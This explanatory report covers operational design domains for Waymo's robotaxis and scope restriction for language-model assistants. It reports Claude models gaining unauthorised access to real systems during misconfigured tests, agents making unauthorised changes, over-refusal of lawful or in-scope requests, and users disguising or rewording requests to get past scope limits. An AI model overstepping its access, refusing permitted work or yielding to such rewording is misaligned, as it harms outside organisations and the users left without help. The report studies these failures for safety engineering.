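Waymo narrowed the ODD much faster than it repaired the software. It applied the flood limits on the day of the flood incident and the May freeway limits one day after the freeway incident. The new freeway software did not reach every driverless car until 29 June, 41 days after those limits took effect.

But a restriction works only if the operator can enforce it. Let H be the set of hazardous conditions and E the set of conditions that the operator actually keeps the vehicles out of. The restriction removes the hazard if

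H ⊆ E

which means that every hazardous condition is also an excluded one. A car can achieve this by recognising the hazard in time. If it can't, the operator can use a map or a schedule to exclude something larger that contains the hazard. Every freeway construction zone is on a freeway, so taking freeways off the map excludes them all, including those that the cars would fail to recognise. Floods are harder to contain. Waymo excluded times and places with a raised risk, and the water in Atlanta rose before the advisory.

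Excluding more than the hazard itself also cancels harmless trips. If one freeway trip in 50 would have met a closed lane, pausing all freeway trips cancels 49 others for each trip that needed cancelling. An operator could instead exclude only the stretches where the road authority has planned work. This would cover the Phoenix closures, which were planned in advance, but not cases where a police patrol holds back traffic without notice.

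The problem's return also suggests that "construction zone" is too broad a category for a single fix. Missing a sign at a closed ramp is a different error from steering between cones to avoid another hazard, and fixing one may not fix the other. Before restoring a condition to the ODD, makers should test many versions of it, including ones that have not yet caused an incident.

Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, as the three at Burlingame did. Their three entries into one closure are therefore weaker evidence about closures in general than entries at three different closures would be. When one car enters a closed lane, the operator can limit repeat entries by immediately removing that stretch from the whole fleet's map.

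### The school-bus recall

A software update led to Waymo's 2025 recall over school buses. The cars were on streets where the company intended them to drive. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed, but some then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the cause as a conflict between the aims of waiting for school buses and not obstructing buses or other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software could classify the car as an obstruction that should move. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

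Waymo repaired the software instead of narrowing the ODD, and installed the update between 5 and 17 November. A narrower ODD would have been an awkward remedy, because keeping the cars off school-bus routes at the start and end of the school day would not have covered late buses and school trips.

That remedy is now in doubt too. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

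The freeway incidents were arguably failures inside the ODD as well, since Waymo had announced that it would drive in areas with construction. But Waymo could stop driving on freeways and keep most of its service, whereas a city taxi service can't avoid school buses.

### Waymo's overall crash record

Waymo's overall safety record is good despite these incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* cites the company's calculation that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo also reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal agencies are investigating a separate collision in January, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school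 in Santa Monica.

Such a record is compatible with a serious danger at roadworks. Suppose a fleet's injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate in most driving but 50 times the human rate near freeway roadworks, where it does 0.1% of its driving. Overall, its rate would be

0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 50 ≈ 0.23

of the human rate, or 77% lower. The invented fleet would still prevent many injuries, but road workers would face an unacceptable risk. California can therefore be right to restrict freeway driving even if Waymo's figures are right. The ban has a safety cost of its own, because some passengers will choose a human driver to avoid a longer trip on surface streets.

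### Working out what an expansion adds

An operator that wants a wider ODD should start with a difference analysis, which identifies every condition that the new ODD permits and the old one does not. If the makers have written both as formulas, a solver can search for examples:

new_odd and not shuttle_odd

Suppose the makers of the shuttle want to permit closed lanes so that the shuttle can run on market days. They divide rain into three levels (none, up to 5 mm per hour, and 5 to 10 mm per hour), light into two (daylight and street lamps), and speed into three (up to 15 km/h, 15 to 30 km/h, and 30 to 40 km/h). That makes 18 combinations, two of which are forbidden by the existing rule on speed in heavier rain. Deleting the words "no closed lanes" would add the other 16, including a closed lane at night in heavy rain, while permitting closed lanes only in dry daylight at up to 15 km/h would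 add one.

They then review everything that depended on the old limit. They had excluded closed lanes because the temporary layout contradicts the map, so the shuttle now needs another way to find its path. The training data need to include cones, barriers and hand signals. The runtime monitor, which used to report any closed lane as an ODD exit, now has to distinguish permitted closures from forbidden ones. The stopping rule must change too, because the usual place to pull over may be full of market stalls.

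Expanding into a new area can require changes to the safety case even when the ODD stays the same. The bodies drafting guidance for UN Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart debated this in 2026. Under the text that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a manufacturer might not need to modify the ODD for a new area that fits the existing limits, provided that the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. It would have to amend the safety case if traffic laws or behaviour differ from those the system has been shown to handle. UN drafts usually put square brackets around wording still under discussion, and an August proposal would remove them from this text.

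In April, WMG proposed a fuller test for a new area. The draft referred to new behaviours or traffic flows, and WMG's version also covers traffic density and new types of moving road user. A neighbouring town with the same kinds of street and weather as the shuttle's current town, but with trams as well, could meet every numerical limit in the ODD and still need new evidence.

The distinction between the ODD and the safety case is sound, because drafters who follow ISO leave other people's behaviour out of the ODD. But it is hard to apply, because behaviour differs a little between any two towns. The makers could measure the differences that matter most. If pedestrians cross against the signal four times as often in the new town, the shuttle will face that situation four times as often, and its old crash estimate will no longer apply.

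Authorities may also review passenger safety as well as the driving. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, ruled on an updated passenger safety plan that Waymo had submitted for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai (CPUC, 2026). The DMV had already approved the larger area.

### From trial to full service

After the difference analysis, the makers can run the new software in shadow mode. The software receives live sensor data and calculates what it would do, while a person or the existing software drives. This puts nobody at additional risk, but it can't show how people would have reacted to the new software's choices, such as whether shoppers would have stepped back if the vehicle had passed a market stall half a metre closer.

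In supervised operation, the new software drives with a trained person ready to intervene. The supervisor may prevent failures that the makers need to count, so the makers should simulate what would have happened without each intervention. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo combines closed-course trials with phased testing on public roads.

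The makers should decide in advance what results the system must achieve before release (the entry criteria). Otherwise a team under pressure to launch can adjust the standard to fit the results. By the rule of three, if the shuttle handled 300 different closures without a wrong entry, the makers could be 95% confident that it wrongly enters fewer than 1% of closures. If the town has 60 closures a year, collecting that evidence there would take five years, so the makers would need staged closures or data from other towns. Even then, a 1% failure rate would mean a wrong entry about every 20 months, so they would also have to show that a wrong entry at 15 km/h is unlikely to injure anyone. Authorities can also set criteria. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces stricter readiness criteria for permits.

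A limited release then exposes fewer people to problems the trials did not reveal. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo first offered freeway rides to passengers who had opted in to new features, then gradually added others. Limiting who can ride protects road workers only if it also reduces the number of trips past them.

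A release stage should end after a set number of encounters with the new condition, not on a set date. Suppose the shuttle fails at one closure in 50 and meets two a week. The chance that it completes a four-week stage without a failure is 0.98⁸, or 85%, so a month without failures is weak evidence that it handles closures reliably.

### Safety indicators and rollback

During the release, the operator tracks safety indicators, each with a threshold that triggers action. For closed lanes, these could be the numbers of wrong entries, needless stops and requests for remote help per closure encountered. The operator can count closures from the council's roadworks permits, since the shuttle's own log would undercount them.

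A problem found early can still take weeks to repair. Waymo's field monitoring detected the first school-bus event on 22 September 2025, soon after the company had deployed the new release widely, but the repair didn't reach the last car until eight weeks later. By then the cars had received 12 citations. Once engineers had traced the behaviour to the August release, returning to the previous one might have stopped it sooner, but would also have undone any other improvements in the August release.

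Such a return, called a rollback, is quick only if the operator has prepared for it. The shuttle's makers should keep the old ODD, map and software ready to reinstall, decide what triggers a rollback, and give someone on duty the authority to order it. A single wrong entry might be reason enough to withdraw permission for closed lanes until the makers review it.

The operator also needs a plan for vehicles that are already in the excluded area. California's new rules cover a similar case, in which officials close an area to automated vehicles during an emergency. No more may enter, and those inside must leave.

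Rolling back the ODD alone may not restore the old level of safety. If the shuttle keeps the software written for closed lanes, it will drive on ordinary streets with software its makers may have tested mainly at roadworks. Waymo's August 2025 release caused errors around school buses that earlier releases had not caused. The shuttle's makers therefore have to repeat their tests in the old ODD with the new software before the expansion begins.

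## Whether a domain can be stated for a general-purpose language model

The shuttle's makers can list most of the conditions that make its one task harder, but a general-purpose language model has no single task. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines general-purpose AI systems as those that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. They include chat systems and agents, which plan and act by themselves, for example by controlling a computer. Whether such a model can have an ODD depends on what the ODD would limit.

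### Five things a domain could limit

Suppose the council uses a general-purpose model to build an assistant that answers passengers' questions about the shuttle and issues refunds. The council could limit five things:

| Limit on | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Questions in English, up to 200 words | Software can count words, but judging meaning takes a person or another model |
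| Task | Timetables, stops and refunds | A person or another model has to judge what each request is about |
| User | Passengers with an account | A login, which does not prove who is typing |
| Surroundings | A connection to the current timetable and the refund system, and to nothing else | Engineers can inspect the connections |
| Actions | Refunds of up to £20 | Ordinary software can block a larger payment |

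Meeting one limit does not ensure that the others are met. For example, a passenger with a valid account can ask for help with a tax return, and an appropriate question about refunds can still lead to an incorrect payment.

### The case against limiting the text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 positions to fill, the number of possible inputs is

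100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Most possible 1,000-token inputs to a language model are gibberish, but if even ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs would remain, and a billion tests would cover almost none of them.

A system can have an ODD even if it has a very large number of possible inputs. An image from the shuttle's camera has about 3.1 million values, each with 256 levels, so there are more than 10 to the power of 7 million possible images. The shuttle can have an ODD because its makers describe its surroundings with a few attributes, such as rainfall and lighting. Nobody has agreed on a similar list for text. Length, language and topic are obvious candidates, but two requests can match on all three and require very different abilities.

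Text also lacks an accepted measure of distance. A test in 9 mm of rain is good evidence about performance in 9.1 mm, but "Do I get a refund if I cancel?" and "Do I get a refund if you cancel?" differ by one word and may have opposite answers. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, note that some methods can guarantee a model's behaviour when a limited number of tokens change, but do not capture whether two texts mean the same thing. Models sometimes respond differently to wordings that a person would treat as equivalent. Even identical instructions can produce different plans, because the software usually chooses tokens partly at random. One successful test is therefore weak evidence about similar requests.

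Unlike the rain a shuttle drives through, users also adapt and can look for a system's weaknesses. If a model fails on one request in 100,000, an ordinary user will rarely notice, but someone who wants the failure can keep rewording the request until it appears, then publish the wording. The rule of three, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate when tests produce no failures, assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, and these users deliberately break that assumption. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including scams, surveillance and cyber operations.

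People buy a general-purpose model largely because it can handle requests that nobody foresaw. A restrictive ODD would exclude many of those requests. If the ODD were permissive, its drafters would be claiming low risk for everything they had failed to exclude.

These are good reasons not to define an ODD as a set of texts. They apply much less to the other limits, since the council can block refunds above £20 without predicting what passengers will write.

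### Why safety engineers want a domain anyway

Without an ODD, a developer has to promise low risk everywhere or promise nothing. Hodge and colleagues treat the ODD of a Level 5 vehicle as the whole real world, but this is a poor precedent for a general-purpose model because the vehicle still has only one task, and SAE compares it with a typically skilled human driver. There is no typical human to compare with a system that translates contracts, writes software and answers medical questions.

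Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and procedures, so nobody can make a safety claim about a model without its context of use. For example, aviation can safely use an imperfect weather model because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A highly accurate face-recognition system can be dangerous if its operator uses it to persecute a minority. Dobbe also applies Nancy Leveson's "curse of flexibility" to general-purpose AI. Software has few physical constraints, so developers keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should or should not do.

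Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. His argument supports a narrower conclusion, that nobody can show a model to be safe in isolation. The council might still be able to show that its assistant is safe for questions about the shuttle.

### Khlaaf's proposal

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, made the best-known proposal for applying ODDs to AI in general. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argued that a general model with no stated operating limits has too many possible applications for its risk to be assessed. She compared the problem with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She proposed that AI assessors likewise assess risk separately for each intended use, without first trying to evaluate the model on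 every conceivable task.

Her ODD has five categories:

- the application, chosen from 17 fields such as health, law and defence;
- the people involved, including users, supervisors and those whom the model's output affects;
- the "vector", or part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race and disability;
- assets, such as data, money and equipment.

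Assessors choose an application, work through the other categories and list the hazards that could arise from their interaction. They rate each hazard by severity, from 1 to 4, and by likelihood, from A to E. They then choose measures to reduce the risk, rate it again and repeat until no undesirable risk remains. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training data for a skin-cancer classifier do not properly represent some groups, so the classifier may miss cancers on darker skin. She rates this 2B, meaning critical and probable.

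This is a good way to find hazards, but it is not yet an ODD in J3016's sense. Race and money identify who or what could suffer harm, not whether the system is inside its limits. "Human health" covers both an appointment reminder and a drug dose. A drafter would have to add something like "appointment reminders for adults, with no advice about symptoms" to get a usable boundary.

The method also requires a lot of work. The main headings in Khlaaf's list alone give 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations of people, vectors, characteristics and assets for a single application, so assessors would have to set priorities. Khlaaf does not specify how to determine likelihood, so the "B" in her example is a judgment.

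A more serious difficulty is that the developer of a public chat service cannot assess every intended use before release, because users decide afterwards what to use the service for. Her method suits the council better, because the council has chosen a use and can assess it.

### Military uses

Military systems show how much a model's use matters. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2024) suggested that armed forces may need to insulate their AI systems from commercial foundation models, the general models that other companies build on. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argued that general benchmarks cannot show that a model is fit for tasks such as selecting targets.

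*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark built on military doctrine, offers some support. Some models invented rules when they had to justify an action, and others refused lawful requests. A civilian safety test could count such a refusal as a success.

In Democracy Now!'s August 2026 interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf said that a language model used by the Israeli military had mistranslated an Arabic word for something like "payment" as "payload", which put people on a targeting list before someone caught the mistake. The same error in a hotel booking would have caused brief confusion, yet both errors would count the same in an average error rate for Arabic translation.

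An ODD for such a use would also have to cover the people who check the output. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through a Palantir platform, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or about one every 86 seconds. A single reviewer would have only that long to check each target, while 20 reviewers sharing the work around the clock would have about 29 minutes. Khlaaf warns that people under time pressure tend to approve a computer's recommendations without checking them, so the ODD should state a minimum review time.

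### Limiting capabilities instead of conditions

Leading AI developers have instead set limits based on what a model could do for anyone, whatever the application. Documents such as Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy identify dangerous capabilities, including the ability to give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. The developers test whether a model has these capabilities and apply stronger safeguards if it does.

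This partly answers the input-space argument. If a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, no wording can extract it, so the developer does not have to predict requests. But testers who fail to draw out a capability may have used the wrong prompts, and this reasoning no longer holds once a more capable model has the knowledge. The developer then has to show that its safeguards work against any wording a determined user might try, so the problem of unlimited inputs returns, although only for a few kinds of harm.

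Khlaaf and Myers West object that these frameworks use terms such as "large-scale catastrophe" without numerical thresholds. Conventional safety engineering, by contrast, grades protective functions by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows failure on up to 10% of occasions and the highest on up to 0.01%. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that companies are deciding how much risk the public should bear, which they think democratic institutions should decide.

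Capability limits do not replace an assessment of each use. A model can confuse "payment" with "payload" without having reached any dangerous capability. But assessing each use is not enough either, because the council could assess its assistant perfectly and learn nothing about a stranger who uses the same underlying model to plan an attack. The developer of a public model therefore needs capability limits, and whoever builds an application on it needs an ODD.

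### Limiting surroundings and actions

For agents, Bensalem and colleagues define the ODD as a set of permitted states of the world. Each state covers the physical layout, the sensors and visibility, the context (such as the time of day), the rules on who may authorise what, and social restrictions such as privacy. A separate "autonomy envelope" limits what the agent may do in each state:

(L, Π, H)

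L is its level of autonomy, Π is the set of tools and actions it may use, and H is how long it may continue before a check.

In their example, a caregiver tells a robot run by a language model to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit. A corridor is poorly lit but still inside the ODD, so the robot may use it below a set speed. The ODD's drafter does not need to list the sentences a caregiver might say.

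Bensalem and colleagues check the plan, the surroundings and the execution separately. Suppose these checks succeed in 99%, 98% and 99% of runs. All three then succeed in at least

0.99 + 0.98 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.96

of runs, even if their failures are related. The developers have to estimate the three figures from runs of the actual system, which is difficult because each step depends on earlier ones. They have to estimate them again whenever they replace the model.

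Limits on actions are most useful when the list of tools is short. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones, such as coding agents that can edit files, run commands and use the internet. For a general-purpose agent, Π includes almost anything a computer can do, so the developers have to confine the computer itself. Even with a short list of tools, the council's assistant needs a daily limit on payments as well as a limit of £20 per payment, because 1,000 wrong refunds of £20 would cost £20,000. Neither limit would stop it from giving a passenger the wrong time for the last shuttle.

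A limit on a model's surroundings works only if someone verifies it. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. An independent check of the network connection before each test would have been more reliable than the models' own judgement. But isolation cannot be the only limit, because some tests require a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate British government test in which the testers deliberately gave a model internet access and it took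 unauthorised actions.

### What the EU AI Act and usage policies limit

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a legal concept close to the ODD, called "intended purpose". This is the use a provider intends for its system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Stettinger's *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* draws on the ODD to assess whether high-risk systems comply with the Act.

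The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which take effect in stages, require the provider to assess the risks that arise when a system is used for its intended purpose and when it is misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. Organisations that use such a system must follow its instructions. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover the targeting cases that Khlaaf is worried about.

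A "general-purpose AI model", by contrast, is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many kinds of product. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of these models to document the tasks they intend the model to perform, the kinds of system it can be part of and their acceptable-use policies. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act therefore regulates applications mainly by their purpose, and the most powerful models mainly by their capabilities and large-scale harms.

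A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do. An ODD excludes conditions in which the system might work badly, while a usage policy mostly bans uses that would be harmful if the system worked well. For example, a policy forbids scam letters because a model might write convincing ones. The policy alone restricts only users, but the developer can also restrict the system by adding software that blocks forbidden requests.

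| Concept | What it restricts | Does it limit the system itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The provider's claims and how organisations use the system | Only if the provider builds the limit in |
| General-purpose AI model | Nothing by itself, but it brings duties for the provider | No, though reducing systemic risks may require safeguards |
| Usage policy | Customers' behaviour | Only with blocking software |
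| Capability threshold | Which models the developer may release or use without stronger safeguards | Yes, if the safeguards work |

Suppose a neighbouring town buys the council's assistant and uses it to decide who qualifies for housing benefit. Under the Act, that change of purpose would make the system high-risk and give the town the legal duties of a provider. But the underlying model could process benefit claims as easily as timetable questions, so only the software around it could make the assistant refuse them.

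## Limiting a language-model application to a stated scope

The council wants its assistant to answer requests about the shuttle and decline the rest. This is called scope restriction. The assistant can fail by answering a request outside the scope or by refusing one inside it. Both error rates matter, because an assistant that declined everything would never answer a request outside its scope but would also refuse every request inside it.

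### Writing the scope

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete scope for BankHelper, an invented bank assistant. BankHelper may explain how to check a balance or activate a card, and may answer general banking questions. It may not make payments, reveal account details or give financial advice. It answers anything else with a fixed apology.

Even this careful scope has gaps. "Which of your accounts would suit me?" could be a permitted question about account types or a forbidden request for advice. A customer who wants to make a wire transfer should be directed to customer service under one rule and given the apology under another. The council could avoid some of these problems by writing:

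| Part of the scope | The council's assistant |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Timetables, stops, and refunds of up to £20 |
| Excluded tasks | Everything else, including other council services and legal, tax or medical advice |
| Language | English; other languages get a link to translated timetables |
| Users | Passengers with an account |
| Data sources | The current timetable and the refund system |
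| Unclear requests | Ask one question, then pass the request to a person |
| Mixed requests | Answer the permitted part and decline the rest |

The exclusions apply even when the model's answer would be correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a tool meant to answer questions about a clinical research platform's settings. If the tool recommends a treatment, it may breach regulations or professional rules even if the recommendation is good.

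### Instructions in the system prompt

The simplest method is to state the scope in the system prompt, the text that the developer places before every conversation. The model receives the scope and the passenger's message together and generates a reply. Only its training inclines it to follow the scope, so this method can't guarantee that the reply will stay within it.

Lei and colleagues measured how well it works. They gave each model system prompts for 21 assistants and asked 50 in-scope questions per assistant, which ChatGPT had generated and three people had checked. They also asked 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, first plainly and then disguised as in-scope requests. These are some of the English results, as percentages:

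| Model | In-scope questions declined | Plain off-topic questions answered | Disguised off-topic questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4 | 30.3 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3 | 1.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The benchmark combines these figures into one score, so models with similar scores can make very different errors. GPT-4o mini scored 77 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 80, but GPT-4o mini refused a third of proper questions, while Flash-Lite answered most of the disguised off-topic ones. The plain off-topic questions were also easy to recognise. A bank's customers are more likely to ask about mortgages than about virology.

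Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each message helped some models and harmed others. With the reminder, Llama-3.3 answered only 14.6% of the disguised questions and declined 1.7% of the proper ones, but Flash-Lite declined 43.4% of the proper ones. A developer therefore has to test the wording again with each new model.

Examples of refusals can also make a model refuse tasks it should do. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama-3.1 (8B) wrongly refused none of its ordinary tasks at first, but 14.8% of them with 20 refusals placed earlier in the conversation. The rate for a larger Qwen model reached only 0.8%.

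### A classifier on each request

A classifier is a separate model that labels each message "allow" or "block". Ordinary software enforces the label, so a blocked message never reaches the assistant. Developers can measure the classifier's error rates, but they can't guarantee that it will label any particular message correctly.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier that Uber uses for its customer-facing assistants. It checks each request before it reaches the assistant and each reply before it reaches the user. The team tested it on a benchmark of 2,180 messages for four assistants, covering office work, Slack, banking and travel. Many of the off-topic messages were valid requests for one of the other three assistants, which makes them harder to identify as off-topic than exam questions.

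| What the classifier received | Off-topic messages allowed | Proper messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 42.7% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted requests | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| The same list, revised after studying its errors | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| A list of forbidden requests only | 85.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 3.2% | 8.2% |

This is good evidence for a restrictive scope, since nobody can list every subject a travel assistant should avoid. Using both lists caught the most off-topic messages but more than doubled the wrongful refusals.

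Uber reports that in production the classifier blocks fewer than 1% of the messages it should allow and allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. It also rejects messages above a length limit. Because these make up 2.1% of traffic, the 1% figure presumably excludes them. The classifier classifies each message separately and does not check the actions an assistant takes between request and reply.

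A developer with no examples of off-topic requests can train a detector on in-scope requests alone. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, did this by recording which internal features of a model tend to follow one another as the model processes in-scope text. Their detector was much worse at distinguishing in-scope requests from those just outside the scope than from distant ones, and it did badly on a dataset with 150 narrowly defined types of request.

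### What the error rates mean for 10,000 requests

Suppose the council's assistant receives 10,000 requests a month, of which 3% are outside its scope. Its classifier detects 90% of those and wrongly declines 2% of the proper requests:

| | Answered | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the scope (300) | 30 | 270 |
| Inside the scope (9,700) | 9,506 | 194 |

About 42% of the 464 refusals are wrong, because proper requests are much more common than off-topic ones. Raising detection to 95% would stop 15 more off-topic answers, while halving the rate of false refusals would help 97 passengers. At the rates Uber measured with its revised list, the application would answer about 20 off-topic requests and refuse about 350 proper ones.

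The council has to decide which error is worse. An off-topic poem would do the council almost no harm, but medical advice under its name could hurt someone, so it could set a strict threshold for medical subjects and a looser one for everything else.

### Training the model to decline

Developers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples that pair requests within the stated scope with good answers and requests outside it with refusals. This makes the model more likely to refuse out-of-scope requests and needs no extra classifier, but again it does not guarantee refusal, especially for kinds of request that the examples did not include.

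*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of the methods on small models. In one experiment, Mistral-7B was supposed to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and decline everything else. After fine-tuning, it declined 95% of off-topic requests of the kinds included in its training examples. For kinds absent from those examples, it declined 28%, down from 42% with only a system prompt.

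Two other methods were better than fine-tuning at declining new kinds of off-topic request. Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests, declined 79%, and a small classifier that used the model's internal values declined 91%. But they also wrongly declined 10% and 19% of proper requests, respectively, compared with 1% after fine-tuning. Across their experiments, Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked best when the off-topic examples were varied.

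Fine-tuning can also make a model answer more questions outside its scope. When Lei and colleagues trained Qwen-3 (4B) on 2,000 questions from ten assistants, the share of plain off-topic questions it answered rose from 40% to 97%.

### A fixed menu of actions

The council could instead restrict the model to choosing from a fixed list of actions: show departures, show a stop, request a refund, ask a question or pass the conversation to a person. Ordinary software rejects any other output and fills in the reply from the timetable. The assistant then cannot give tax advice, however a passenger words the request, because no action on the list does that.

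The menu guarantees that the model can take only the listed actions, but the model might still choose the wrong one, such as Sunday's departures for a passenger travelling on Saturday. The menu also makes the assistant less useful for questions that need an explanation.

Some tools need more detailed rules. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to convert a company's written policies, before deployment, into code that checks each action before it runs. For a refund, the council's code could check that the amount is at most £20, that the passenger bought the ticket and that nobody has already refunded it. If the conversion left out the last check, the code would approve every duplicate refund that passed the other two.

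A coding agent needs too many different actions to be limited to a short list of permitted ones, but a written scope for each task can help. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compared three agents on 128 tasks each. Under the original requests, 13, 54 and 24 tasks ended with changes the user had not authorised. With an explicit scope, none did, and the software that checked permissions wrongly blocked about 6%, 1% and 0% of actions. The agents attempted nothing outside the scope in these runs, so the experiment could not measure how often the checker would miss such an attempt.

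### Requests that are partly in scope

A single question to a chatbot can involve more than one of a company's rules. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, found this in 47.6% of the 1,000 cases they examined from deployed chatbots. For example, a shop's assistant may be allowed to describe products but not to give personal medical advice. If a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, the assistant should describe the lunches without giving medical advice.

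Liu and colleagues wrote 900 such requests for 30 invented companies and tested nine models, most of them released in 2026. Error rates ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% and averaged 33.1%. Five of the models were also tested on the same rules one at a time, and made errors in only 2.4% to 4.2% of cases. In most failures, the reply either left out permitted information or included something forbidden, but not both.

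They also tried 90 requests on three real municipal chatbots, which handled 44 of them wrongly. The researchers chose requests likely to cause trouble, so these figures do not estimate the error rate in ordinary use. The results do show that a council can't test each rule separately and assume the combinations will work.

A classifier that can only allow or block a whole message is poorly suited to messages that mix a proper request with an improper one. Uber's classifier blocked 92.2% of such messages. A passenger who asked about a refund and a tax bill together would probably get help with neither.

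### Declining, asking or passing to a person

A text assistant can usually decline a request outside its scope, whereas a shuttle in heavy rain has to find somewhere safe to stop. When the assistant declines, it should tell the user what it can do and where else to go.

Asking the user for clarification works well when a request is unclear. "Can I get my money back?" might refer to a shuttle ticket or to council tax, and one question would settle which. Asking could also prevent many of the 194 in-scope requests in the example from being refused, though it would add a message to the conversation.

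Some requests need a person. If a passenger writes that someone is trapped in the shuttle's door, the message is outside the assistant's scope of timetables, stops and refunds, but a standard refusal could be dangerous. The assistant should give the emergency number and alert staff, so it has to check for emergencies before it checks scope.

Software is less reliable at noticing distress. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an assistant that asks customers follow-up questions before routing them to help. Automated and human ratings of its conversations agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration. The paper suggests having people check emotionally sensitive cases.

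Passing everything to staff would be expensive. At four minutes each, the 464 declined requests would take about 31 hours a month.

### Testing the scope and revising it from logs

Before any model answers, Liu and colleagues write down what the reply to each test request must include and what it must avoid. If a passenger asks for a refund and for help with council tax, the reply must start the refund and must not explain tax bands. Testers can then judge the reply without reinterpreting the whole scope.

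Evaluators should score how well an application keeps to its scope separately from the quality of its writing. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that a specialised assistant seldom recognised requests for kinds of molecule outside its scope, yet an automated judge consistently rated its replies clear and relevant.

After launch, the council can find most wrongful refusals by reading all 464 refusals. Wrongful answers are harder to find, since only 30 of the 9,536 answered requests were off-topic. A random sample of 500 answered requests would contain one or two of these on average, and would have about a 20% chance of containing none. The council therefore also needs a test set of requests whose correct treatment it already knows.

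Uber revises its lists in the following steps:

1. A stronger model judges logged messages without seeing the classifier's decisions.
2. People review the cases where the two disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.
3. Developers use some of the errors to draft a new list and test it on separate examples.
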